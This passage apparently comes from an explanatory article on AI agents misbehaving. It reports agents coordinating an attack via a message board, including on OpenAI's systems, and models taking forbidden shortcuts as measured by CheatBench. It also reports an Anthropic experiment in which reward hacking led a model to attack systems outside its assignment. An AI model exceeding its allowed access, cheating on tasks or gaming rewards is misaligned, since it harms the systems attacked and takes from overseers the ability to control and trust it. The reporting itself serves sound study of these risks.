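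Even in the Hugging Face case, where the investigators had unusually good data, the proportion of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents one counts. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched. They were 58 per cent of the agents that ever used the message board. Of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in. The last figure is the most relevant to predicting what an agent will do when it meets such an opportunity, but these agents could see what the others were doing, so they were not 533 independent cases.

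A benchmark avoids part of this problem by giving every model the same tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, which estimates how likely a model is to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest estimate, at 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Grok's was 78 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. This partly supports the critics of the chess experiment, though the ExploitGym agents also had a plain instruction.

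Outsiders also depend on developers for much of what they know. OpenAI limited the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded messages agents had exchanged during training in May and the part of the attack on OpenAI's own systems that came after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators took no payment and say they have disclosed every important redaction. They could not run new tests on the research model behind most of the attack. Their inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

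According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to address both questions and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Experiments can help answer the question about training. Financiarul reports that Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one simulated security exercise, it tried to get the right answers by attacking systems outside its assignment.
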